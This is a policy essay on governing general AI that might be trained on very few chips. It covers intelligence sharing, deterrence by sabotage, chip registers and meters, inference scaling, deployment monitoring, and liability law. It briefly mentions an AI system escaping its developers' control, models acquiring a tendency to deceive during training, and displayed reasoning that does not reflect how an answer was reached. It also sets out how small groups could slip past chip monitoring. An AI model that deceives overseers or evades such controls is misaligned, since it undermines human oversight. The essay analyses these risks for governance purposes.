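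Sharing intelligence about an efficient AI algorithm could spread the algorithm itself. Evidence strong enough to prove that someone had found a way to train general AI on ten chips might include the method, and every agency that received it could then build the same thing. By contrast, a photograph of a tunnel at a suspected nuclear site does not show an ally how to enrich uranium. Even a vague warning about the algorithm could leak as a rumour and encourage other groups to look for it. AI Frontiers makes the related point that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. Governments could reduce the danger by sharing the names and locations of those involved but not the technical findings, and by letting a small group of experts from several countries examine the evidence in one secure place.

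No international body looks for secret AI projects and shares its findings between states. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The channel could help if an AI system escaped its developers' control and both governments wanted to contain it, but a government hiding a project would not report it there.

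The United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other members set up a network of national AI institutes in November 2024, without China. The institutes' staff compare methods for testing AI models, so they could judge whether a seized system was dangerous, but they don't gather intelligence and would need somebody to give them the system.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues supports independent intelligence work by the United States and China, which its members would combine with police work, power records and inspections to locate AI chips. Barnett suggests that rivals could start now by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their AI can do. Baker and colleagues recommend that states respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding a pause or imposing a partial penalty. This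 would give an accused state time to prove its innocence, but a project that needs only ten chips could finish in the meantime.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale, proposed that states should deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI, at first with covert or open cyberattacks and perhaps by bombing data centres. Under the plan, rivals would watch each other's projects, prepare the means of sabotage, keep talking, and build data centres far from cities.

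In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. They think the right measures could turn that impulse into a stable form of deterrence. Large sites are vulnerable to attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

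AI Frontiers objects that states could not watch one another well enough. Monitoring chips and data centres may reveal little about progress, which can also come from new algorithms. A breakthrough might happen faster than spies could report it, states would have to watch many laboratories, and the spying might itself provoke a conflict. A state that feared missing a rival's breakthrough might strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, the threat would rest on ballistic missiles alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

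Deciding whether to strike would be hard, because most alarms could be false. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a secret ten-chip project. If it does, the agencies have a 50 per cent chance of noticing, and if it doesn't, they have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. The probability of an alarm is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12 per cent, and a state that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent rival about four times out of five. The lack of an alarm would not reassure it much either, since it would lower the chance of a secret project only from 5 per cent to about 3. These figures are invented, but the record on Iraq suggests that such error rates are not absurd.

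The proposal also depends on there being something worth destroying. Losing ten chips would set a project back about $300,000 and perhaps a few weeks, and the team would still know the method. To stop the project, an attacker would have to target the team's members. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in its attacks of June 2025, and many observers blame it for earlier killings, yet others trained in the same work survived. A government would have to be sure it had identified the right people, and a rival could retaliate by killing its scientists. If thousands of people had learned the method, no state could deter them all this way.

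Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang considered AI that needs less computing power. They wrote that AI-assisted verification could deal with it "in the far future", but a response in AI Frontiers says those tools don't yet exist. Malfunction deterrence would be more useful if Greenblatt is right that the first version of a new approach would run at massive scale. The project would then fill a large data centre for perhaps a year, where satellites could find it and rivals could threaten it. Meanwhile, its developers would be trying to make the method run on fewer chips, so a rival that waited for certainty could lose its only visible target.

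## Monitoring the chips that run AI

Spying and sabotage work best against projects that fill a large building. A group that trained general AI on ten chips would probably escape both, but it would still need chips to run the AI, and each running copy would take up computing power. The computing power available to run general AI would therefore limit what people could do with it, even if anyone could make it.

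### How many workers a chip can run

Suppose an AI needs *c* FLOP per second to think as fast as a person, and its owner's chips supply *C* FLOP per second. The owner can run *C* ÷ *c* copies at human speed, or half as many at twice the speed.

Byrnes has tried to estimate *c* from the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he counts 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second crossing synapses, the connections between neurons. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip can do nearly that much. In January 2023 he thought it 75 per cent likely that one high-end gaming PC could run general AI at human level and speed. A reader objected that the brain's signals are sparse and that Byrnes had ignored basic differences in how ordinary chips run neural circuits. If the reader is right, counting signals could understate the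 hardware required.

The table assumes one H100 for each human-speed worker. This is more cautious than Byrnes's upper bound, which would let an H100 run about ten. The table also assumes that copies work around the clock, for 168 hours a week compared with a person's 40.

| | Group with 16 H100s | Data centre with 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at human speed | 16 | 200,000 |
| Equivalent in full-time human workers | 67 | 840,000 |
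| Time to do 10,000 years of full-time work | about 150 years | about 4 days |
| Cost of the chips, at $30,000 each | $480,000 | $6 billion |
| Electricity | 16 kilowatts | 200 megawatts |

The times in the third row are underestimates for any job in which some steps must wait for others, which includes most research. The ratio between the two owners is 12,500 to one for any value of *c*, if they use the same algorithm. But whether the small group matters at all depends on *c*. If a human-speed worker needed 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 16 chips would run a single copy at about a sixth of human speed, while the data centre would run 2,000 copies at human speed.

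Better algorithms would also lower *c* over time. If it fell threefold a year, as the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given performance did between 2012 and 2023, then after about nine years 16 chips could do what 200,000 can do at the start. The data centre's owner would gain just as much, so the small group would stay equally far behind, but it would eventually be strong enough to do serious damage. Copies of the AI could speed this up, since, as Barnett points out, a model able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly just by running, without more large training runs.

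### When running costs more than training

Developers of language models have been moving towards systems that take more computing power to run, because "reasoning" models give better answers when they work for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) works out what would follow if most future gains came from using more computing power to run models. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to run a model improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in the computing power used to train it.

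Ord expects this would make each new model less disruptive at first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can later run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, the same chips could run only 1 per cent as many. The first AI able to do a person's job might then cost more than the person's wages, so governments and safety researchers could study it before it changed the economy.

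Theft and open release would matter less for the same reason. Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for every answer it gives. If people use the model as widely as today's leading ones, those answers will cost far more than the training did. An open-weight model that needs a lot of computing power for each answer is less useful to the people who download it, so most of them could do less harm with it.

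A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says only that theft and open weights would matter "somewhat" less, and it makes an exception for biological weapons. Someone seeking help with such a weapon might need very good answers to just a few questions. Running models for longer would let more of them reach the necessary level, so this risk could grow.

A formula from the first version shows how cheap a few good answers would be. Ord approximates the total computing power used over a model's life as

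*C* ≈ *ND* + *P* + *dNI*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, *P* the compute for later refinement, *d* the number of answers the model gives, and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4 he uses *N* = 10¹², *D* = 10¹³ and *I* = 10³. Pre-training then takes about 10²⁵ FLOP and each answer about 10¹⁵, which is one second's work for an H100 at peak speed. Running the model overtakes pre-training only after ten billion answers. A group with 16 H100s could spend 10,000 times the usual amount on a single question in about ten minutes at peak speed, or perhaps an hour or two in practice. Chips limit how many questions the group can ask, but hardly limit how hard the model works on one of them.

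Ord's reassurance about theft applies only if AI is expensive to run. Even if an H100 ran only one human-speed copy, as the table assumes, the $30,000 chip would do the work of about four full-time employees for several years. A stolen or published algorithm would then be extremely valuable, because whoever obtained it could afford to run it.

Developers might also turn a model that needs a lot of computing power to run into one that needs little. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. The program searched through thousands of possible moves before each turn, and its developers then trained it to predict the result of that search without searching. They repeated the two steps many times. With search, the final program had a rating of 5,185, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Ord thinks language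 models might improve in the same way, but stresses that nobody knows whether it would work. If it did, each copy would need fewer chips, and limits on the computing power used to run models would restrain people less.

### What this does to training thresholds

By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more deployment compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The first amount of training compute is well below both the European and Californian thresholds, and the second is above both. The main obstacle is that extra running time often stops helping after a certain point, and raising that point takes research. Developers have made progress. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

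Ord would still keep the thresholds, because models trained with more compute can also benefit from running longer and will probably remain the most capable. He suggests that regulators allow models large amounts of running compute during tests, or add a lower threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to reason at length, though he admits that a second threshold would make the rules more complicated. In the earlier version, he also explained that a threshold based on running compute would be harder to write, because it would depend on what each user does with a model instead of regulating the model itself as a dangerous object.

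According to a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported results of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* describes two further problems. First, developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities with a fixed amount of computing power, so the results can be out of date once somebody runs it for longer. Smaller models that reason at length have beaten models 14 times their size running at standard settings. Second, auditors often cannot see the reasoning of closed models, and the reasoning that a model displays does not always reflect what produced its answer.

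Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the maximum reasoning they allow for each request, test for dangerous abilities at that maximum, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Companies could start doing all of this now, although the records would be useful only if they reflected how the model reached its answers.

According to *The Inference Gap*, the gaps grow when a model works as an agent, calling itself and other tools many times to finish one task. The total computing power can then far exceed what was used in training, according to the paper's accompanying poster. By Ord's figures, this is true of a popular service but not of a single task. Three hundred calls of 100,000 tokens each come to 3 × 10⁷ tokens, about 1/300,000 of what a model like GPT-4 reads in training.

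The proposed reforms would work for a company that runs its own model for paying customers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as they like, and a group with its own secret algorithm would not declare anything.

### Registers, locations and customers

Officials who want to limit how many copies people run need to know who has the chips. The simplest way to find out is to require owners of large clusters to report them. Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, did this for clusters that had fast connections and exceeded 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as Ansari recounts. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so the rule would have covered the data centre in the table above but not one a third of its size.

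The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets a far lower threshold. It would require every connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had watched them being destroyed. Owners could keep their chips, though a small company might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

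The line is at 16 partly because large training runs are slow on so few chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at realistic speeds need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where their draft requires approval, but two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it forbids a training run. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the line by accident. A lower line would be harder to enforce because smaller sites are harder to find. The team suggests the coalition might still have to lower it, perhaps to eight.

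For low-compute general AI, the rule would mainly limit how much AI a group could run without registering. A group could legally run 16 human-speed copies without telling anyone, or about 160 if Byrnes's upper bound is right. The draft would forbid owners to connect small stocks of chips to get around the limit. But separate copies don't need fast connections to do useful work, and Ord notes that computing power for running AI is much easier to spread over many places than computing power for training it. He expects this to weaken data centre monitoring, customer checks and chip export controls.

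A register is reliable only if the chips stay where it lists them. Barnett suggests that governments require the next generation of chips to confirm their location securely before they will function, using a mechanism that the owner cannot switch off. Such a check could use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. This could reveal that somebody had smuggled a chip abroad, but not what the chip was doing. It would also do nothing about chips that stayed in the country where their owner bought them.

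By early December 2026, neither the US Remote Access Security Act nor the three chip bills that congressional leaders wanted to attach to the annual defence bill had become law. The Commerce Department's November rule has a limit of about 750 H100s. If each chip can run one copy of an AI at human speed, a Chinese company could rent enough chips from each foreign data centre to run about 750 copies without anyone needing a licence.

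Checking customers is also harder when they run models than when they train them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attributes this to differences between the customers. A training run involves a few large, identifiable clients who rent many chips for weeks, whereas a service that runs models receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Checking the identity of everyone who sends a request would cost a lot and catch little. It makes more sense to check customers who rent whole chips, because they can run whatever model they want.

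### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they might want to know what the chips are doing. The draft agreement would let owners keep running existing AI models but forbid them to train powerful new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors require slow cables between servers, because training a model across many chips needs much faster connections than running one. Owners could then run models but not carry out a large training run. Slow cables would do little to prevent a training run that fitted on ten chips, since it would hardly need connections between servers. An AI that kept learning while it worked would also blur the distinction between training and running.

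Inspectors could also check whether chips run only approved models. The operator would record each job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on their own machines and compare the results. If an operator falsely described 1 per cent of its jobs, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false entry. If only one entry in 1,000 was false, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The operator might leave forbidden jobs out of the record, so inspectors would also have to compare the recorded work with how long the chips had been busy.

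None of this would reveal whether someone was using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. Many AI companies already monitor users' requests, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they catch. The team thinks such monitoring will become harder as AI becomes more capable, and may become impossible.

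Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people run AI. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, though that doesn't show that a regulator could trust them. The 20 methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. He rates none of them as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A person who retrains an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though controls on the platform that hosts it can remain. A second expert checked seven of the ratings, chosen at random, and agreed with five but was more cautious about the other two.

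Meters built into the chips might eventually give more reliable evidence. Ansari compares three designs. The first places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops the chip when its licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, but an attacker could reach every block. The second puts one guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third and cheapest would adapt the counters that H100s already contain, which were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering. Nobody has built a working prototype of a chip meter for governance, so wide adoption is years away.

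### What a small group could still do

Limits on the computing power used to run AI work only on chips that officials can find. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, perhaps a million might escape a thorough search. If each chip can run one AI worker at human speed, those chips could run a million copies, or supply 62,500 groups with 16 chips each.

Monitoring only newly made chips would miss this existing stock. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the world's computing power, so it would remain even if new chips soon supplied most of that power. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so if officials tracked every new chip from the factory, most of the unrecorded ones would eventually wear out or become obsolete. Such tracking is feasible while a few companies still make nearly all AI chips.

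Gaming chips are harder to monitor. The stock figures leave them out, and so do Ansari's ratings, which rely on evidence from large commercial providers. Scher and colleagues would identify AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which gaming chips lack. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip can run a human-level AI, millions of homes already have the necessary hardware. Governments could then enforce a limit only by monitoring home computers, an outcome Scher and colleagues want their research ban to prevent.

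Many harms would also need only a few copies. Sixteen chips would give a terrorist group the equivalent of 67 full-time experts, more scientific help than most such groups could recruit. A fraudster or a hacker might need only one copy. But deployment compute does limit harms that depend on scale, such as replacing much of a country's workforce, running millions of persuasive conversations at once, or supplying an army with planners and engineers.

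Barnett concludes that it is much harder to control the running of AI models than their training. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. To contain a dangerous model after training, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, either to detect forbidden work or to confirm that they ran only approved models. If the developers had published the model, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. He therefore advises governments to prevent such models from being trained at all.

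That advice assumes that training an AI takes many more chips than running it. If ten chips were enough for training, governments could not rely on preventing it, and large deployments would be the main thing they could still see. The limit would not stop a determined group from using general AI, but it would keep most of the world's AI labour where officials could find it. Governments and companies defending likely targets would then have far more copies of the AI working for them than a small attacker would.

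Monitoring chips also works at all three stages. Before discovery, governments could register large data centres without knowing which algorithm they would later run. While the algorithm was secret, its holder would probably need many chips to profit from it, and a sudden order for them might reveal the secret. After the algorithm had spread, a register would still show who could run hundreds of thousands of copies of the AI. Although governments can make owners report existing chips within months, they would have to wait years for chips with built-in meters.

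### How much inspectors need to see

Monitoring intrudes more on privacy the closer it gets to what users write. Ansari observes that inspecting individual requests directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on it is still undeveloped. People ask AI about their health, marriages, debts and legal troubles. If a service answered a billion requests a day and a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, its staff would have 100,000 innocent conversations to read every day. A government that collected the same data could use it for mass surveillance.

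Other methods reveal much less:

| Method | What inspectors see | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Total power drawn by a site | Roughly how many chips are busy |
| Billing records | Customers, chip types and hours rented | Who can run many copies |
| Customer checks | Identity, owners and stated purpose | Whether a banned organisation is renting |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | The sampled jobs only | Whether the operator runs what it declares |
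| Reading requests | Everything users write | What users are trying to do |

Ansari considers billing records the easiest to use, since cloud companies already collect them to charge customers and detect fraud. But they don't cover chips a company owns and uses itself, and one provider cannot see what a customer rents from another. Electricity figures disclose the least, but they cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published how often they would raise a false alarm. He also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

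Rerunning a sample of jobs exposes some private data, but inspectors could do it on sealed machines that output only whether the results match. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to receive only what they need for verification, not the military secrets or personal data that chips may also hold. They would accept less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, but they warn that other countries might think this unfair.

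Officials could enforce a cap on how many copies of an AI someone runs by counting chips and hours, without reading anyone's requests. They would need to read requests only to catch harms that take few copies, and people planning those harms could avoid the inspectors by running the AI on their own chips. Reading everyone's requests would therefore tell a government much more about ordinary users than about the people it was looking for.

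## Rules and liability for those who deploy AI

Officials can count chips to learn who could run many copies of an AI, but not whether the owner uses those chips carefully. Legislators can address this by basing duties on how people use a system, what it can do in tests, or the size of the company behind it. Courts can also make people pay for harm their AI has caused. In principle, none of these tools requires counting FLOP, so they could apply as easily to an AI trained on ten chips as to one trained on ten thousand.

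### Rules on use

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules of this kind. It treats AI as "high-risk" in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure, and in the safety parts of products such as medical devices and machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check the data behind it, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. An employer or bank that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to supervise it. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

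Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A bank that used general AI to decide who gets a loan would have the same duties however the AI had been trained. But legislators can only list uses they foresee, and people would keep finding new uses for general AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that users can rarely detect dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive.

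They also think rules on use can burden more people than rules on models. Their example is a Texas bill that was under consideration until March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI decision that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking or health care. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

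### Rules on tested abilities

The European Commission can also place a general-purpose model under the AI Act's strictest duties even if it was trained with little computing power. It may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on the model's capabilities, its autonomy and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore regulate a general AI trained on ten chips, but only if its maker had put it on the European market.

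The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers in the United States cannot design their systems to meet those criteria.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write good criteria yet. Researchers disagree about how to measure properties such as deception, and a dangerous ability may appear during training, when it is hardest to assess. A law that applied only once a developer had found such an ability would also give developers a reason not to test for it. Officials could avoid this by running the tests themselves, but only if they knew the model existed.

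Brain-like AI would pose another difficulty because it would keep learning. Byrnes points out that it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later, so a single test before release would soon be out of date.

### Rules on firms

Illinois, California and New York base an AI developer's duties partly on its revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models and, from 2028, hire independent auditors every year. California and New York use the same revenue threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier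 AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three laws apply the revenue test only to developers that have already used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. A company earning $50 billion a year would therefore have no duties under the Illinois law for a general AI it had trained on ten chips. Legislators could close this gap by covering developers with high revenue regardless of how much compute they used. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

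Such laws are politically feasible. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that the bill passed the state's House unanimously and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. One reason may be that the bill requires little of developers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Illinois can fine a company for breaking its safety plan, but the company writes the plan. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

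Congress is considering a similar approach in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the bill would base developers' duties on their size and replace differing state rules with a national standard.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating firms instead of models. Drug regulators approve each product separately because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory, while bank regulators watch the whole institution because a failure anywhere in it can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, because their models change every few months while the list of companies at the frontier changes slowly. Some of the worst risks also don't come from any one model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to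 notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures.

One sample rule would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI, which would exempt small companies. If a company divided its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, courts could treat them all as one business, as they already do in banking and labour law.

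If a covered company discovered how to train general AI on a few chips, regulators could already require it to protect the method, vet its staff and report the discovery. Legislators would not have to describe the algorithm in advance, which they could not do.

The rule would not cover a small group. Ten researchers paid $500,000 each and ten H100s would cost about $5.3 million, or half a per cent of the limit. Even Ineffable Intelligence would have to spend nearly all of its $1.1 billion in one year to reach the limit. The sample text also refers to training on "extensive, diverse datasets", which might exclude an AI that learns from its own experience, though Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the text only as an illustration.

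They accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread beyond the leading firms, and say they have no "very good answer" to that. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt the limits would work without close cooperation between countries. They would still regulate the largest firms, because those firms would build the most powerful systems.

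### How a lawsuit would work

Regulators have to decide in advance whom to watch, but anyone who suffers harm can sue afterwards. American courts are already hearing cases about chatbots, including lawsuits by families who blame a chatbot for a suicide.

In most such cases the claimant has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

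*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the reduction in the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million safety test that would have halved a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The test would have prevented $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it was negligent.

The claimant has to find such a precaution and show that it would have prevented the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this will be extremely hard with advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he adds that under current American law the claimant cannot argue that the developer should not have built the system.

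Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. American courts already use it for abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and a company that blasts with dynamite, both of whom must pay for injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts could put the training and use of unpredictable AI in the same category, or a state legislature could tell them to.

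In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the standard for liability. General AI has many uses, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. Courts can consider those benefits when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm. But he would make carelessness easier to prove. If an AI did something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In such cases, his position would be close to Weil's.

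Under either rule, the claimant must prove which system did the harm. Weil expects that victims can often trace AI harms to a particular system and company. That is plausible while a few companies run the most capable models, but much less so if tens of thousands of groups can train general AI, as Byrnes expects. A hospital that lost its records to an anonymous AI-run cyberattack might never learn whom to sue. In 1980 California's highest court let women harmed by a drug seek damages from its main makers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell who had made which pill. A court could not divide damages this way among thousands of secret AI developers with no market shares.

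### Two European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. If a developer or user of AI had broken a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI to behave as it did, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

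The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, now law, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the claim is probably right. Makers remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale from their updates or from the system's own learning.

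The directive applies no matter how a company trained its AI, but only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A business that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

### When the developer cannot pay

Liability encourages caution only if the developer has something to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 article as the "judgment-proof problem". If a developer with assets *A* has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, its expected payment is at most

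*p* × min(*A*, *H*),

because it cannot pay more than it owns. The expected harm to everyone else is *p* × *H*. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $10 million:

| Developer's assets | Expected payment | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | 0.01% |
| $100 million | $100,000 | 1% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 10% |
| $10 billion or more | $10 million | 100% |

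Suppose a $50,000 test would halve the risk. The test would spare other people $5 million in expected harm but reduce the smallest developer's expected payment by only $500, so the threat of a lawsuit gives that developer almost no reason to pay for the test. If victims also had only a one-in-ten chance of proving who caused the disaster, the developer's expected payment without the test would fall from $1,000 to $100.

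Liability also gives large companies too little reason to prevent disasters they couldn't pay for. In Noema, Weil describes an AI that kills a million people, a harm that would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance policy. So the maker would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead. Low-compute general AI would make this problem much more common, because people with few assets could build systems able to do great harm.

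### Paying for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so Weil would make developers pay earlier. American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would have courts award them when an AI caused a smaller harm that showed it could also have caused an uninsurable one.

Suppose a company's AI has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $2 million, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. To make the company bear the disaster's expected harm of $10 million a year, a court would have to add $10 million ÷ 0.1, or $100 million, to the damages for each small accident. If small accidents were as rare as disasters, the court would have to add $10 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that his method would deter developers poorly if they expected few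 near misses.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. Weil would therefore base the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. Judges would need reliable estimates of such risks, which nobody can yet provide for general AI.

American courts have no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen, so Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. But the Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the $100 million in the example is 50 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that was likely to happen, which might allow some awards above that limit.

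### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before training or releasing advanced AI, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer who underestimated the risk would then have to convince an insurer, which would have its own money at stake. For $10 billion of cover against a 1-in-1,000 annual risk, the insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year, ten times the assets of the smallest developer in the table. If the developer could show that the risk was one in a million, the price could fall to $10,000 a year.

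Insurers would struggle to set such prices because there is no record of AI disasters. American nuclear power shows one way around this. Since 1957 reactor owners have had to carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each site, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all of them must contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund cover about $16 billion. Large AI companies could set up a similar fund, but a secret project would not apply for insurance, so the regulator would first have to find it.

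Experts disagree about how much governments should rely on liability. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued in 2024 that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers do not bear the risks they impose on other people. In a later article, Ramakrishnan warned that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating those risks, since their findings could become evidence against them. He also wants independent experts or officials to check the companies' work.

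Some legislators would weaken liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the law that passed, would protect frontier developers who publish safety documents from liability for critical harms, unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. This would remove negligence claims for critical harms, where such claims matter most.

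### A system that nobody sells

Most of these rules assume somebody will offer the AI to customers. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone does so, and perhaps before the developers make much use of the system themselves. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that engineers would achieve more by improving the system than by preparing the current version for customers, and that developers might also hold that version back out of safety or ethical concerns. He allows that some early version might earn money in a field such as robotics.

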